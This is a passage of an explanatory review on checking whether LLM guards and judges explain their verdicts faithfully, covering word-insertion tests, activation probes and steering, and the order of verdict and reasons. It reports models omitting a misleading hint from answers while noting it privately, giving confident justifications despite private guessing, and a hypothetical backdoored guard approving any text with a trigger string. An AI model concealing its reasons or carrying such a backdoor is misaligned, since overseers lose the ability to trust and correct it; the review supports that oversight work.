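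An edit can reverse a classifier's label without showing which words the label depended on. In the example that accompanies the prompts, a review calls a film "dull, predictable" and says that it "failed to engage the audience", and the edited version calls it "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". That edit would reverse the label of any competent classifier, including one that responds only to the word "dull". An overseer could check whether an edit is minimal by undoing its changes one at a time and seeing which ones the new label depends on.

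She could also ask a second model to write an edit for the same message. If the second model's edits reverse the guard's labels just as often, the guard's success is evidence only of general knowledge about what makes messages harmless. The study has no such comparison, and in its basic version the model received the text and its label in a fresh prompt, much as an outsider would. Failed edits are more informative than successful ones. A small Llama model predicted that its edits would reverse its labels and was wrong 97% of the time, so its edits are no guide to its behaviour.

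The guard described earlier blocks any message containing "kill". If asked to make "I'm going to kill him tonight, where does he park?" acceptable, it might replace "kill" with "meet", and the label would change to "safe". The same would happen with a guard that understands threats. An overseer could tell the two guards apart with an edit that removes the word but keeps the threat, such as "He won't wake up tomorrow, where does he park?"

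### Choosing a test for a guard or a judge

All these tests require the overseer to run the system on new inputs, which she can normally do if the system is a guard or an LLM judge. The studies above used classification and question answering, so she would have to measure her own system instead of relying on their scores.

The tests she can run depend on the model's output format. She can run all three on a guard that writes a critique after its label, like ThinkGuard. If a guard writes only a label and category codes, there is no explanation to search for the inserted word. She can still find out which words change its labels. If a second model supplies the explanations, the tests will measure how well that model describes the guard. The same applies to a scalar reward model, except that she would look for insertions that reverse its ranking of two answers. An LLM judge can explain its choice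 between two answers, but she has to insert the word into only one of them and keep their order fixed.

Verdict-first systems are somewhat easier to test. The probability of the first token shows how far each insertion moved the verdict, and the overseer can use these probabilities in the correlational test. With a reasons-first system, she needs repeated runs or a temperature of zero, so that she doesn't mistake a chance change in the reasons for an effect of the insertion.

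Word insertion suits an overseer who suspects that explanations leave things out, but it takes many runs. If 5% of insertions change the verdict, she needs about 2,000 insertions to collect 100 changed verdicts. At 1.4%, she needs about 7,000. With 100 changed verdicts, a score of 0.60 has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. She also needs the explanations for unchanged verdicts, because without them a guard that repeats the whole message in every explanation will look perfect.

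The prediction test suits an overseer who wants to learn the system's rule. She could take pairs of similar messages from the guard's logs, show a colleague the first message and its label, and ask the colleague to predict the second label with and without the guard's explanation. A third condition using another model's explanation would show whether the guard's own explanation adds anything.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

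Parcalabescu and Frank object that these tests don't measure faithfulness, because they never examine the process that produced a verdict. The tests compare what a model writes in different situations, so they measure only whether its outputs are consistent with each other. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that a faithful explainer must be self-consistent, but a self-consistent model could still produce its verdicts and its explanations by quite different internal processes. They mention the possibility of a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well until a particular trigger appears.

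Existing tests gave different results when run on the same 11 open models and five tasks, which would be surprising if they all measured the same property. Later studies also disagree about whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. Siegel and colleagues found a clear improvement with size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found one in the Qwen family but none among proprietary models, and Parcalabescu and Frank could neither detect nor rule out a relationship.

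Their own measure, CC-SHAP, repeatedly hides random parts of the input to estimate how much each word contributes to the verdict and to the explanation, using Shapley values from game theory. It then compares the two sets of contributions. This avoids editing the input to provoke a new answer. If "secretly" contributed heavily to the label "unsafe" but hardly at all to the sentence about rivers, the guard would get a low score. Parcalabescu and Frank present CC-SHAP as a small step towards the model's inner workings, but still call it a measure of self-consistency.

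The objection is a sound warning about high scores, but low scores are harder to dismiss. If inserting a single word flips a verdict, the verdict depends on that word in that message, whatever happens inside the model. An explanation that never hints at this dependence is incomplete, and no discovery about the model's internal workings would change that. To predict later verdicts, an overseer also needs explanations that are consistent with the system's behaviour, whether or not they describe how it works inside.

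The experiment with swapped explanations also helps in interpreting high scores. If explanations helped only by making a plausible case for the verdict, another model's explanation of the same verdict should help just as much, but it helps 2 to 4 points less. A model's explanations therefore contain something specific to that model, though this need not be a report of the process behind the verdict. A model that tends to think about pay when it judges employees may also tend to write about pay when it explains those judgments, even if neither habit depends on the other.

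The objection is strongest for inputs that nobody thought to test. Suppose a guard has learned to approve anything that contains a certain string, perhaps because someone tampered with its training data. Its explanations could pass tests with 20,000 word insertions and predict its verdicts on every pair in the logs, because neither the insertions nor the pairs would include the string. An overseer would have to find the string by chance or detect signs of the exception in the guard's internal computations.

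## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its computation for signs of when it reached a verdict and whether its explanation draws on the computation behind that verdict. Tests that only run the model on new inputs can't show either. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers try to predict the verdict from the activations before the model states it. They then alter the activations to see whether the verdict and the reasons change.

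### Predicting the verdict before the reasons

A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one for a reasons-first guard, a researcher could run the guard on 1,000 messages, recording the label it eventually gives each one and its activations just before it starts writing reasons. She then subtracts one average from another:

w = mean activations before "unsafe" − mean activations before "safe"

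For a new message, the probe measures how closely the activations point in the direction w. If this measurement predicts the label well, the activations contained information about the label before the guard had written any reasons. Probes are usually scored by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random "unsafe" case above a random "safe" one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

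*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used this method on five small models that reasoned before answering questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) predicted whether four reasoning models would refuse or comply with a request. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether two reasoning models would call a software tool.

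| Study | Choice | AUC at the start of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Anachronisms and social norms | 0.99–1.00 |
| Cox and colleagues | Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 |
| Cox and colleagues | Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 |
| Ri and colleagues | Refuse or comply | 0.84–0.95 |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Call a tool or not | Above 0.90 |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 65.4% of the logic questions right without reasoning and 89.6% with it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On general knowledge questions, the probes predicted the final answer long before another model could find it in the text. For 215 of 522 questions, the DeepSeek-R1 probe's confidence in one answer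 started at 90% or higher and never dropped below 90%. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the model reading the text improved at almost the same rate, which suggests that DeepSeek-R1 was working out the answer as it wrote.

Other evidence also shows answers forming during the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to stop and answer after each step. Accuracy was 14% after the second step and 27% after the third, and reached its full 56% only after the last. Whether a model commits to an answer early therefore depends heavily on the task.

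Safety decisions seem to be among those a model makes early, but a probe can predict a verdict that the model hasn't yet settled. By the time it starts reasoning, the model has processed the whole request, and a blatant request for bomb instructions makes a refusal likely however the reasoning goes. Ri and colleagues checked that the first word of the reasoning didn't reveal the outcome, but a classifier that reads only the request would be a tougher comparison.

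Their resampling test is better evidence of commitment. They cut off each model's reasoning at several points, sampled eight final responses from each point, and calculated

4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of responses that refused. The result is 0 if all the responses agree and 1 if they split evenly. After only 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2 for every model. A cut-off point from which 5% of responses refuse would score 0.19.

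The reasoning sometimes switched between arguments for refusing and for complying, which looks like deliberation. Between 71% and 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the final response. An overseer who reads such a passage shouldn't assume that the decision was close.

### Changing the activations

To test whether a probe's direction affects the verdict, researchers add some of it to the activations while the model runs:

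new activations = old activations + α × w

In this technique, called steering, a positive α pushes the model towards one verdict and a negative α towards the other. When Cox and colleagues steered their models, the answers often flipped, and did so more often than after equally strong pushes in a random direction. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' study, the strongest pushes reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. Pushing along a direction taken from an unrelated task reversed no decisions.

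The written reasons often changed to support the new answer. One model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player, which made a sentence about him sound plausible. In other cases, the model's premises were true but its conclusion didn't follow from them. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", it normally replied that it had no tool for playing music. After steering, it wrote that the only available tool set the volume, and so "the correct action is to set the volume to 100". Two LLM judges classified such changes. In one test, they agreed on 58 reversed decisions and classified 53 of them as cases where the model had invented facts or user wishes.

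These experiments resemble those that swap a person's choice, except that the researchers impose the verdict from inside the model. An overseer who knows who Messi is would still spot the false premise and recheck the verdict.

The steering results don't prove that the model had committed to its answer early. Cox and colleagues added the steering direction at every token, including those in the final answer, so they may have changed the answer directly. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins. They also found that steering had little effect on the one reasoning model they tried. Both steering studies used models with at most 9 billion parameters.

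### Commitment in LLM judges

An overseer without access to a judge's activations might look at the probability of its first token instead, but this works only if the judge starts with its verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that three Qwen3 judges started with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs. When forced to choose at that point, the judges mostly picked whichever answer came first in the prompt. Across 924 such pairs, swapping the order of the answers changed the forced choice 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judges could write out their responses.

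A judge that starts with a letter may not have committed to it. On up to 5.5% of pairs, judges opened with one letter and then reasoned their way to the other. An overseer who records only the first letter would get those verdicts wrong and would mistake the argument against that letter for a defence of it.

Token probabilities are no more useful for showing when a reasons-first judge settled on its verdict, because the reasons written before the verdict already contain the choice. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that a low probability for another verdict is therefore no evidence that the judge never considered it.

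In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) located the verdict within the layers of 41 judges. They copied activations from a run on a changed input into the original run, one layer at a time, and recorded the earliest layer at which this reliably flipped the verdict. The median was 58% of the way through the network. They could read the verdict directly from the activations, using the model's own output layer, only from a median of about 91%. The verdict may therefore be taking shape before researchers can read it this way.

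The same study shows why a judge may not use information that is present in its activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts matched the human label only 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. A probe trained on the same judges' activations matched it 84.6% of the time. Much of that came from a shortcut, since always choosing the shorter answer would have scored about 80%. But the probe still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, compared with 50.7% for a control with shuffled labels.

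The judges thus contained information about the better answer, even though they usually chose the worse one. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a probe can decode some information, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. They provide evidence for the first two and leave the third open, as do most probing studies.

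A verdict-first judge might draw on this unused information when it explains its verdict. In the bridge example, a judge could pick summary B because of its length while the judge's activations also registered the wrong month, and the explanation might mention the month. Mukherjee and Sitaram measured only verdicts, so their results don't show how often this happens.

Their edits could also help an overseer check an explanation. In each judge, they found a direction that represented length, and removing it changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. If removing that direction made the judge switch from B to A, length must have contributed to its choice, and an explanation that cited only the cost and the detour would be incomplete. The overseer would have to suspect length before running this test, because a probe that predicts the verdict doesn't identify what caused it.

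### Explanations that share the verdict's computation

When a verdict-first judge explains itself, it can still draw on the vectors it stored while reaching its verdict. This works even if an overseer asks a week later, as long as she sends the same model exactly the same text, because the model will compute the same vectors again. A different model would compute different ones. Some of the vectors would also be missing if the software had deleted hidden reasoning that came before the verdict.

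Access to these vectors doesn't guarantee that the explanation uses them. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) built LR-GUARD, a guard designed to connect the two. They started with a slower guard, the teacher, which writes the best harmless reading of a prompt, then the best harmful reading, then a comparison of the two readings. LR-GUARD replaces this text with 32 special tokens at the end of the prompt: eight for the harmless reading, eight for the harmful one and 16 for the comparison. It processes these tokens in one pass, then outputs a label and, for unsafe prompts, the phrases that made them unsafe, as some other guards do.

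If someone asks for the reasons, a second adapter (a small set of extra weights on the same underlying model) writes them from the stored vectors for the prompt and the special tokens. The adapter runs after the guard has chosen the label, and its text never affects the decision, so these are post-commitment explanations. Unlike a verdict-first judge, the adapter doesn't receive the label, so it can't simply write reasons to fit it. If the reconstructed comparison favours the harmless reading and the label is "unsafe", the overseer has reason to recheck the decision.

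The design saves a lot of time. Processing one prompt at a time, LR-GUARD took 0.51 seconds per prompt and the teacher took 9.82, a speed-up of 19.4 times. With 50 prompts at once, the speed-up was 10.9 times. When LR-GUARD also wrote out its reasons, it took 2.80 seconds for a single prompt. It was nearly as accurate as the teacher on one standard test, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 88.9 against 89.1.

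Islam and colleagues compared the reconstructed reasons with the teacher's and found average semantic similarities between 0.83 and 0.89, on a scale where 1 means two texts have the same representation. This shows that the adapter learned to write like the teacher. But the teacher is a different model, so its reasons describe at best how the teacher decides. Suppose LR-GUARD blocks a question about killing a frozen program because of the word "kill". A reconstruction that discusses software, as the teacher's text would, could score highly without mentioning that the word caused the block.

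The adapter could also earn a high similarity score without using the 32 special tokens. The stored vectors cover the prompt too, and a model trained on thousands of the teacher's texts could probably guess from the prompt alone what the teacher would write.

A replacement test shows that the special tokens carry information that affects the label. Islam and colleagues replaced the activations at those 32 positions, in every layer, with activations from another prompt of similar length that the guard had labelled correctly. When both prompts had the same correct label, the probability of that label rose on average. When the other prompt had the opposite label, the probability of the original prompt's correct label generally fell.

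However, the test measured only the label's probability, not whether the reconstructed reasons also changed. An overseer could extend it by replacing the activations for the question about the frozen program with those from a real threat, then asking for the reasons. If the label changed to "unsafe" and the reasons described a threat, that would be good evidence that both draw on the same states. If the label changed but the reasons still discussed software, the adapter would be relying on the prompt.

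### Training models to describe their decisions

Another approach is to train a model to report what drives its choices. Such reports are hard to check unless the real drivers are known, so Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented preferences and trained them into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They made up 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights from −100 to 100 for five features of the options, such as ceiling height and floor area. The models saw 50 choices by each decision-maker but never the weights.

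The researchers then estimated each model's actual weights from new choices and asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature. They asked in separate conversations so that the model couldn't work out its weights by looking back at its choices. The table gives the correlation between reported and actual weights, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Reports about | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
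| Trained-in preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the models already had | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Versions of the models without the trained-in preferences guessed the weights little better than chance (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense can't explain the results in the first row. The researchers trained the models to self-report using examples of correct reports, then tested them on decision-makers not in those examples. For comparison, the highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for people's reports about their own choices is about 0.80.

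The last row matters most to an overseer because nobody had trained those preferences into the models. She doesn't need a judge to report weights she already knows, so training in self-report is valuable only if it carries over to preferences she hasn't measured. Here it did, though both kinds of preference concerned choices between options with listed features. The reports also describe a general rule rather than one verdict, so an accurate report that a judge gives length a weight of 40 may not show whether length decided the bridge case.

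Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models were introspecting, that is, drawing on information about their own workings. Training the models on choices may also have taught them to make matching statements about themselves. If so, later training might change the choices without updating the reports.

Earlier introspection experiments leave a similar doubt. As Plunkett and colleagues recount, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own outputs, and each model did so better than other models could. But a model could do this by working out its answer internally and reporting some feature of it, without any insight into why it gave that answer. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. The same doubt applies to the small advantage that models' own explanations had over another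 model's in the counterfactual tests.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) addresses the harder question of whether a model can learn to describe its own internal representations and mechanisms, and whether it can describe them better than an explainer derived from another model. The answer would help a developer decide whether to build a guard's explainer from the guard itself, as LR-GUARD does, or from a separate model.

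### Reasoning that the user doesn't see

Reasoning models allow a simpler comparison between the long working text and the explanation shown to the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer, and counts how often the models mentioned the hint in each.

| Mentions of the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the working text and the answer | 32.4% |
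| In the working text only | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

When the answer left out the hint, the working text still mentioned it 82% of the time. An overseer who can read both texts could therefore find most of these omissions. The figure is approximate because it comes from a keyword count.

The size of the gap varies between models. In Young's experiments, which also used keywords to detect acknowledgements, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its working texts and none of its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged them in 97.8% of its working texts and 5.3% of its answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard belongs to the same family as GPT-OSS-120B. The hints were in question-answering tasks, so the same gap may not appear in moderation, but a developer who stores only gpt-oss-safeguard's answers would be wise to check.

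Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, looked for direct conflicts between the working text and the response to the user in eight open-weight models. They examined cases where a change in the setting or a misleading cue had altered the answer. In more than 30% of these cases, the two smallest models reached one answer in the working text and gave the user another. All eight models sometimes wrote in the working text that they were unsure or guessing, then gave the user a confident justification. In one example, the model wrote that its result wasn't among the options and attributed this to a typo or its own miscalculation, then responded to the user that option A was correct "based on the provided information".

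An overseer would want to know about such a guess because it bears on whether the verdict is wrong. The working text is therefore worth keeping, even though the resampling results for safety decisions suggest that the model may also write much of it after committing early to a verdict. Attempts to save time can shrink this record. When Yang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to solve problems within a set number of tokens, the working text fell from 78% of its output to 33%, and the model more often left out what had influenced its answer.

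## Experiments that reverse the order of verdict and reasons

If written reasons help a system decide, moving them in front of the verdict should change some of its verdicts. Researchers test this by giving a model the same input twice and changing only whether it writes the verdict or the reasons first. The order can affect accuracy (how often the verdict is right), stability (whether the verdict survives irrelevant changes) and faithfulness. Improving one need not improve the others. For example, a judge that always picks the shorter of two answers is perfectly stable but often wrong.

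Some studies compare reasons-first output with a bare verdict instead of a verdict followed by reasons. Bare verdicts and verdicts followed by reasons should be nearly the same, but asking for an explanation in the prompt might still affect the choice. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with three open-weight models that played respondents in a US survey on affordable housing. Choices followed by a brief explanation matched choices made without one 96.4% of the time for Qwen 2.5 14B and 98.6% for Gemma 3 12B, but only 79.4% for Phi-4 14B.

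### Accuracy

Putting the reasons first doesn't reliably make verdicts more accurate. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro label documents and quote the passages that supported each label. They tested both orders, label first and quotes first, on 300 items sampled from each of five datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

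| Task | GPT-4, verdict first | GPT-4, reasons first | Gemini, verdict first | Gemini, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 89.7 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| Scientific claims | 87.0 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| Personal attacks in comments | 79.0 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
| Comparisons of medical treatments | 87.0 | 88.8 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| Health claims | 83.5 | 78.3 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

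GPT-4 did significantly better with the verdict first on the paragraph questions, the scientific claims and the health claims. It scored higher with the reasons first only on the medical comparisons, and that score covers only 179 of the 300 documents because GPT-4 failed to produce a valid quotation for the rest. Gemini showed no significant difference on any task. The paper's introduction concludes that order does not matter, which fits Gemini's results better than GPT-4's. Both models are now several generations old.

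A model that has to quote evidence first may pick a misleading passage and then base its verdict on it. Elbakian and Carton found that wrong labels in the reasons-first runs were linked more often to misleading quotations than to missed key passages. This could be a particular problem in moderation, where a harmless comment contains nothing to quote.

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model scored other models' text from 0 to 2. Its scores agreed better with human annotators when it gave the score before the explanation. The researchers needed only the scores, so they could also stop the model after about 10 tokens instead of 150.

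Reasons-first judging did better in *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality* (Tseng, Akgun and Liu, 2026), where GPT-5.1 rated draft questions for a statistics course either directly or after analysing each one in writing. With the instructors' original rubric, written analysis raised agreement with human raters on a question's cognitive depth from 70.5% to 87.0%. On openness, meaning how freely students can answer, agreement rose only from 55.7% to 63.0%. Rewriting the rubric with explicit decision rules helped more, bringing agreement to 95.0% on depth and 83.3% on openness without any written analysis. Adding the analysis then raised agreement on openness to 94.5%.

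The gain in the reasons-first condition may have come from the steps GPT-5.1 had to follow rather than from the order of writing. It had to list plausible student answers and work through a classification before it chose a level. A judge that only wrote a paragraph of reasons before its score might have gained less.

*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. It tested two models with about 7 billion parameters on questions about images. One task was to say whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. On contradictions, Qwen-VL's F1 score was 79.2 when it gave its reasons first and 52.1 when it gave its verdict first. The other model, LLaVA, did better with the verdict first, scoring 75.6 compared with 62.4 with the reasons first.

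Another of their tasks shows how such figures can mislead. The model had to choose which of two images matched a caption. In one set of 200 tests the first image was always correct, and in another set the second was.

| Qwen-VL's accuracy | Verdict first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| First image correct | 42.5% | 71.5% |
| Second image correct | 82.5% | 55.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.5% |

The average barely moved, although each row on its own suggests that order has a large effect. Order did change how often the model picked each position. Assuming every wrong answer named the other image, Qwen-VL picked the first image 30% of the time when it answered at once and 58% of the time when it gave reasons first.

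Formatting also affects the comparison. With the reasons first, Qwen-VL more often ended with an answer that wasn't allowed, such as "None of the options provided" or a caption of its own. After Liang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on explanations in both orders, most of these errors disappeared and the two orders led to the same verdict far more often. On the task with supporting and contradicting images, the verdict-first versions did 1 to 5 points better on all three labels after fine-tuning.

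Differences between tasks and models probably explain much of this disagreement. Writing out steps helps when a model can't reach the answer in a single pass, as with the logic questions given to Gemma 2 9B. It helps less when the model only has to recognize something, such as an insult. A model trained on one format may also do worse in the other for reasons unrelated to judgment. An overseer would therefore have to compare the two orders on her own guard. If the two orders give different verdicts on 10% of messages, she needs about 500 correctly labelled messages for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference in accuracy.

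### Stability

Feng and colleagues measured stability by showing a judge the same two answers twice, with their order swapped. A stable judge prefers the same answer both times. The judges normally wrote an explanation and then a verdict, but in a follow-up experiment they gave only the verdict. The answers in the easy pairs came from six models of varying ability, and those in the hard pairs came from a single model. The table covers six of the 13 judges and gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge's two verdicts conflicted.

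| Judge | Easy, with reasons | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with reasons | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

Without written reasons, 10 of the 13 judges became less stable on the easy pairs. On the hard pairs, seven became less stable and six more stable. Feng and colleagues suggest that only weaker judges need the reasons. GPT-4o-mini doesn't fit this pattern, since it was the second least stable judge on hard pairs, yet it improved without written reasons. The small changes in Gemini 2.5 Pro are hard to interpret because it can reason before it writes its answer, even when the prompt forbids an explanation.

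When a judge wrote one rubric for each question and applied it to all the answers, instead of finding new reasons for every pair, conflicts between the two positions fell by 16.1%. Some of the instability therefore seems to come from judges changing their standards from one pair to the next, which they can do whether or not they explain themselves before giving a verdict.

The housing survey has no correct answers, so it can only measure how stable the models' choices are. When the models in Cai and colleagues' study gave reasons before choosing, their choices differed from their bare choices, made without reasons, in 20.6% of cases for Qwen, 29.7% for Phi and 35.3% for Gemma. Each response was a separate run, so some of these differences are due to chance. The runs in which the models chose before giving reasons provide a rough estimate of how many. Gemma's choices in those runs differed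 from its bare choices in only 1.4% of cases, so nearly all of its 35.3% is probably due to the written reasons. Phi's differed in 20.6% of cases, so about 9 points of its 29.7% are probably due to the reasons.

These changes may not show up in an average. When the models wrote reasons first, Gemma's average support for housing fell by 0.36 points on a four-point scale. Phi's average hardly moved, because 15.3% of its choices became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive. A company could miss such changes if it compared only the share of messages its guard blocks in each order.

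### Faithfulness

Liang and colleagues argue that if explanations reflect a model's reasoning, the order should make little difference, and that large differences are a sign that the explanations don't drive the decision. The opposite inference is at least as reasonable, because a judge that ignores its own reasons would give the same verdict in both orders. If the bridge judge picks summary B when it answers at once, but summary A after writing a comparison that mentions the wrong month, the disagreement suggests that the comparison influenced the verdict. LLaVA's verdicts on the image-matching tests agreed across orders at least 94.6% of the time, because it almost always picked the first image.

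Even a changed verdict doesn't show that the content of the reasons mattered, since writing any text first might have changed it. To test this, a researcher could replace the judge's comparison with one that argues for the other summary and see whether the judge then chooses that summary.

Even if reasons written before a verdict influence it, they may not explain it faithfully. Siegel and colleagues ran their word-insertion tests with the reasons before the verdict and with the reasons after it, and reasons don't score higher on those tests just for coming first. The headline scores average over the two orders, so they can't show whether either is better. Hong and Roth's observers did about equally well with reasoning written before an answer and explanations written after it.

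The order can also change what the reasons are about. In the housing survey, the models cited distance from the proposed building more often when they gave their reasons before choosing, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi and 14 for Gemma. An overseer therefore can't reliably explain a verdict-first guard's verdicts by rerunning it with the reasons first, because the second run may reach different verdicts and cite different considerations.

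### Recording the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues designed a protocol called Proof-Before-Preference to stop judges from choosing reasons to match an early decision. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and backs each note with a quotation. It can't change the notes afterwards. It then scores each summary from the notes alone, and the totals determine the verdict. For the bridge summaries, the judge's notes on accuracy might include the reopening date quoted from the article and the wrong month quoted from summary B.

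They compared this protocol with a verdict-first judge and a judge told to consider the same four criteria. Five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters used each protocol on 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so a tie was usually the right verdict. Two human annotators judged 94 and 92 of 100 sampled pairs to be ties.

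The researchers varied only the labels on the summaries. In four conditions, the judges saw no labels, labels crediting summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to older software (which the paper calls the true labels), the same labels swapped, or an impressive but uninformative badge. In a fifth, the judge reached a verdict under the swapped labels and then received the true ones. These are the verdicts of one judge, Gemma-2-9B, counted as ties, choices of summary 1 and choices of summary 2.

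| Protocol | No labels | "True" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 0 / 540 / 460 | 0 / 1,000 / 0 |
| Criteria-guided | 840 / 97 / 63 | 215 / 680 / 105 |
| Evidence first | 937 / 34 / 29 | 925 / 39 / 36 |

Across the five models, these labels increased the share of verdicts for summary 1 by 29 to 49 percentage points with the verdict first, by 55 to 71 points with criteria, and by at most 1 point with evidence first. The larger increase with criteria is only weak evidence that criteria make matters worse, because the verdict-first judges had less room to move. They never called a tie and chose summary 1 about half the time without the labels, and three of the five chose it every time with them.

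Tapwal and colleagues' main measure hides the size of these movements. Let F be the increase in the share of verdicts for the summary that the label favours, O the increase for the other summary, and T the increase in ties, with any decrease counted as zero. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the anchoring ratio is:

anchoring ratio = F / (F + O + T)

The ratio can reach 1.00 even when few verdicts move. Suppose a judge starts with 900 ties and 50 choices of each summary. After the labels appear, it has 890 ties, 60 choices of the favoured summary and 50 of the other. Only 1% of verdicts moved, but F is 0.01 and the other two terms are zero, so the ratio is 1.00. Gemma's verdict-first judge also scored 1.00, with 46% of its verdicts moved. The evidence-first version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.77 because its choices of summary 1 rose from 58 to 68 and those of summary 2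 from 57 to 60. The paper also reports F by itself, which is the better guide.

The protocols differed most when the researchers corrected reversed labels. The verdict-first judges then changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, the criteria-guided judges 76% to 82%, and the evidence-first judges 5% to 22%. Other results in the paper make it harder to treat this as strong evidence that verdict-first judges follow labels. With the verdict first, Mistral-7B chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs under both the true and the reversed labels, yet it changed 76% of its verdicts when the labels were corrected. The content of the labels can't explain those changes. Mistral-7B may have revised its verdicts just because it was told that the earlier labels were wrong.

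The paper is also inconsistent about the reversed labels. With the verdict first, every model chose summary 1 more often with these labels than with none. The main text describes this as almost no anchoring, since the labels now favoured summary 2, but an appendix describes it as strong anchoring. The reported distances between the old and new explanations are also doubtful. When the verdict stayed the same, they averaged 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, but by the paper's formula, two unrelated texts would score about 0.5.

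Tests that change a summary's wording avoid the confusion over labels. The researchers padded one summary with redundant text, or made its tone more assertive without changing the facts. Padding moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the padded summary when the verdict came first, 9% to 14% with criteria, and at most 2% when the evidence came first. The results for tone were similar.

Even so, the study can't isolate the effect of order. The criteria-guided judge is supposed to write notes and scores before deciding, but the printed prompt puts the verdict field first and a short explanation second, as in the verdict-first prompt. The evidence-first protocol puts the verdict last, but it also adds quotations, fixed notes, separate scores and a sum, and any of these changes might have produced the improvement. Fixing the notes also makes it hard for a judge to revise its verdict, even when a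 note is mistaken.

Tapwal and colleagues ran each condition once and give no confidence intervals. Shifts of 30 or 40 points in 1,000 pairs are far too large to be chance, but the ten extra choices behind Qwen's ratio of 0.77 could be. The evidence-first judges called ties on 82% to 94% of pairs, which suits paraphrases. A more serious gap is that the paper doesn't show how often this protocol picks the better summary when one contains a real error. The protocol would still help an overseer, because she can look up each quotation in the article.

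### Telling reviewers in advance that they must explain

A comparable experiment on people varied when they learned that they would have to justify a judgment. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*, Tetlock (1983) gave participants evidence from a criminal case, with some reading the prosecution's evidence first and others the defence's. Participants gave too much weight to whatever they read first unless they knew before reading that they would have to explain their verdict. Learning this only after reading did not prevent the error.

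Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this and many related experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that having to explain a judgment encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion, and they must not know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, and be interested in how the person reached the judgment. People who know the audience's view tend to drift towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own defence.

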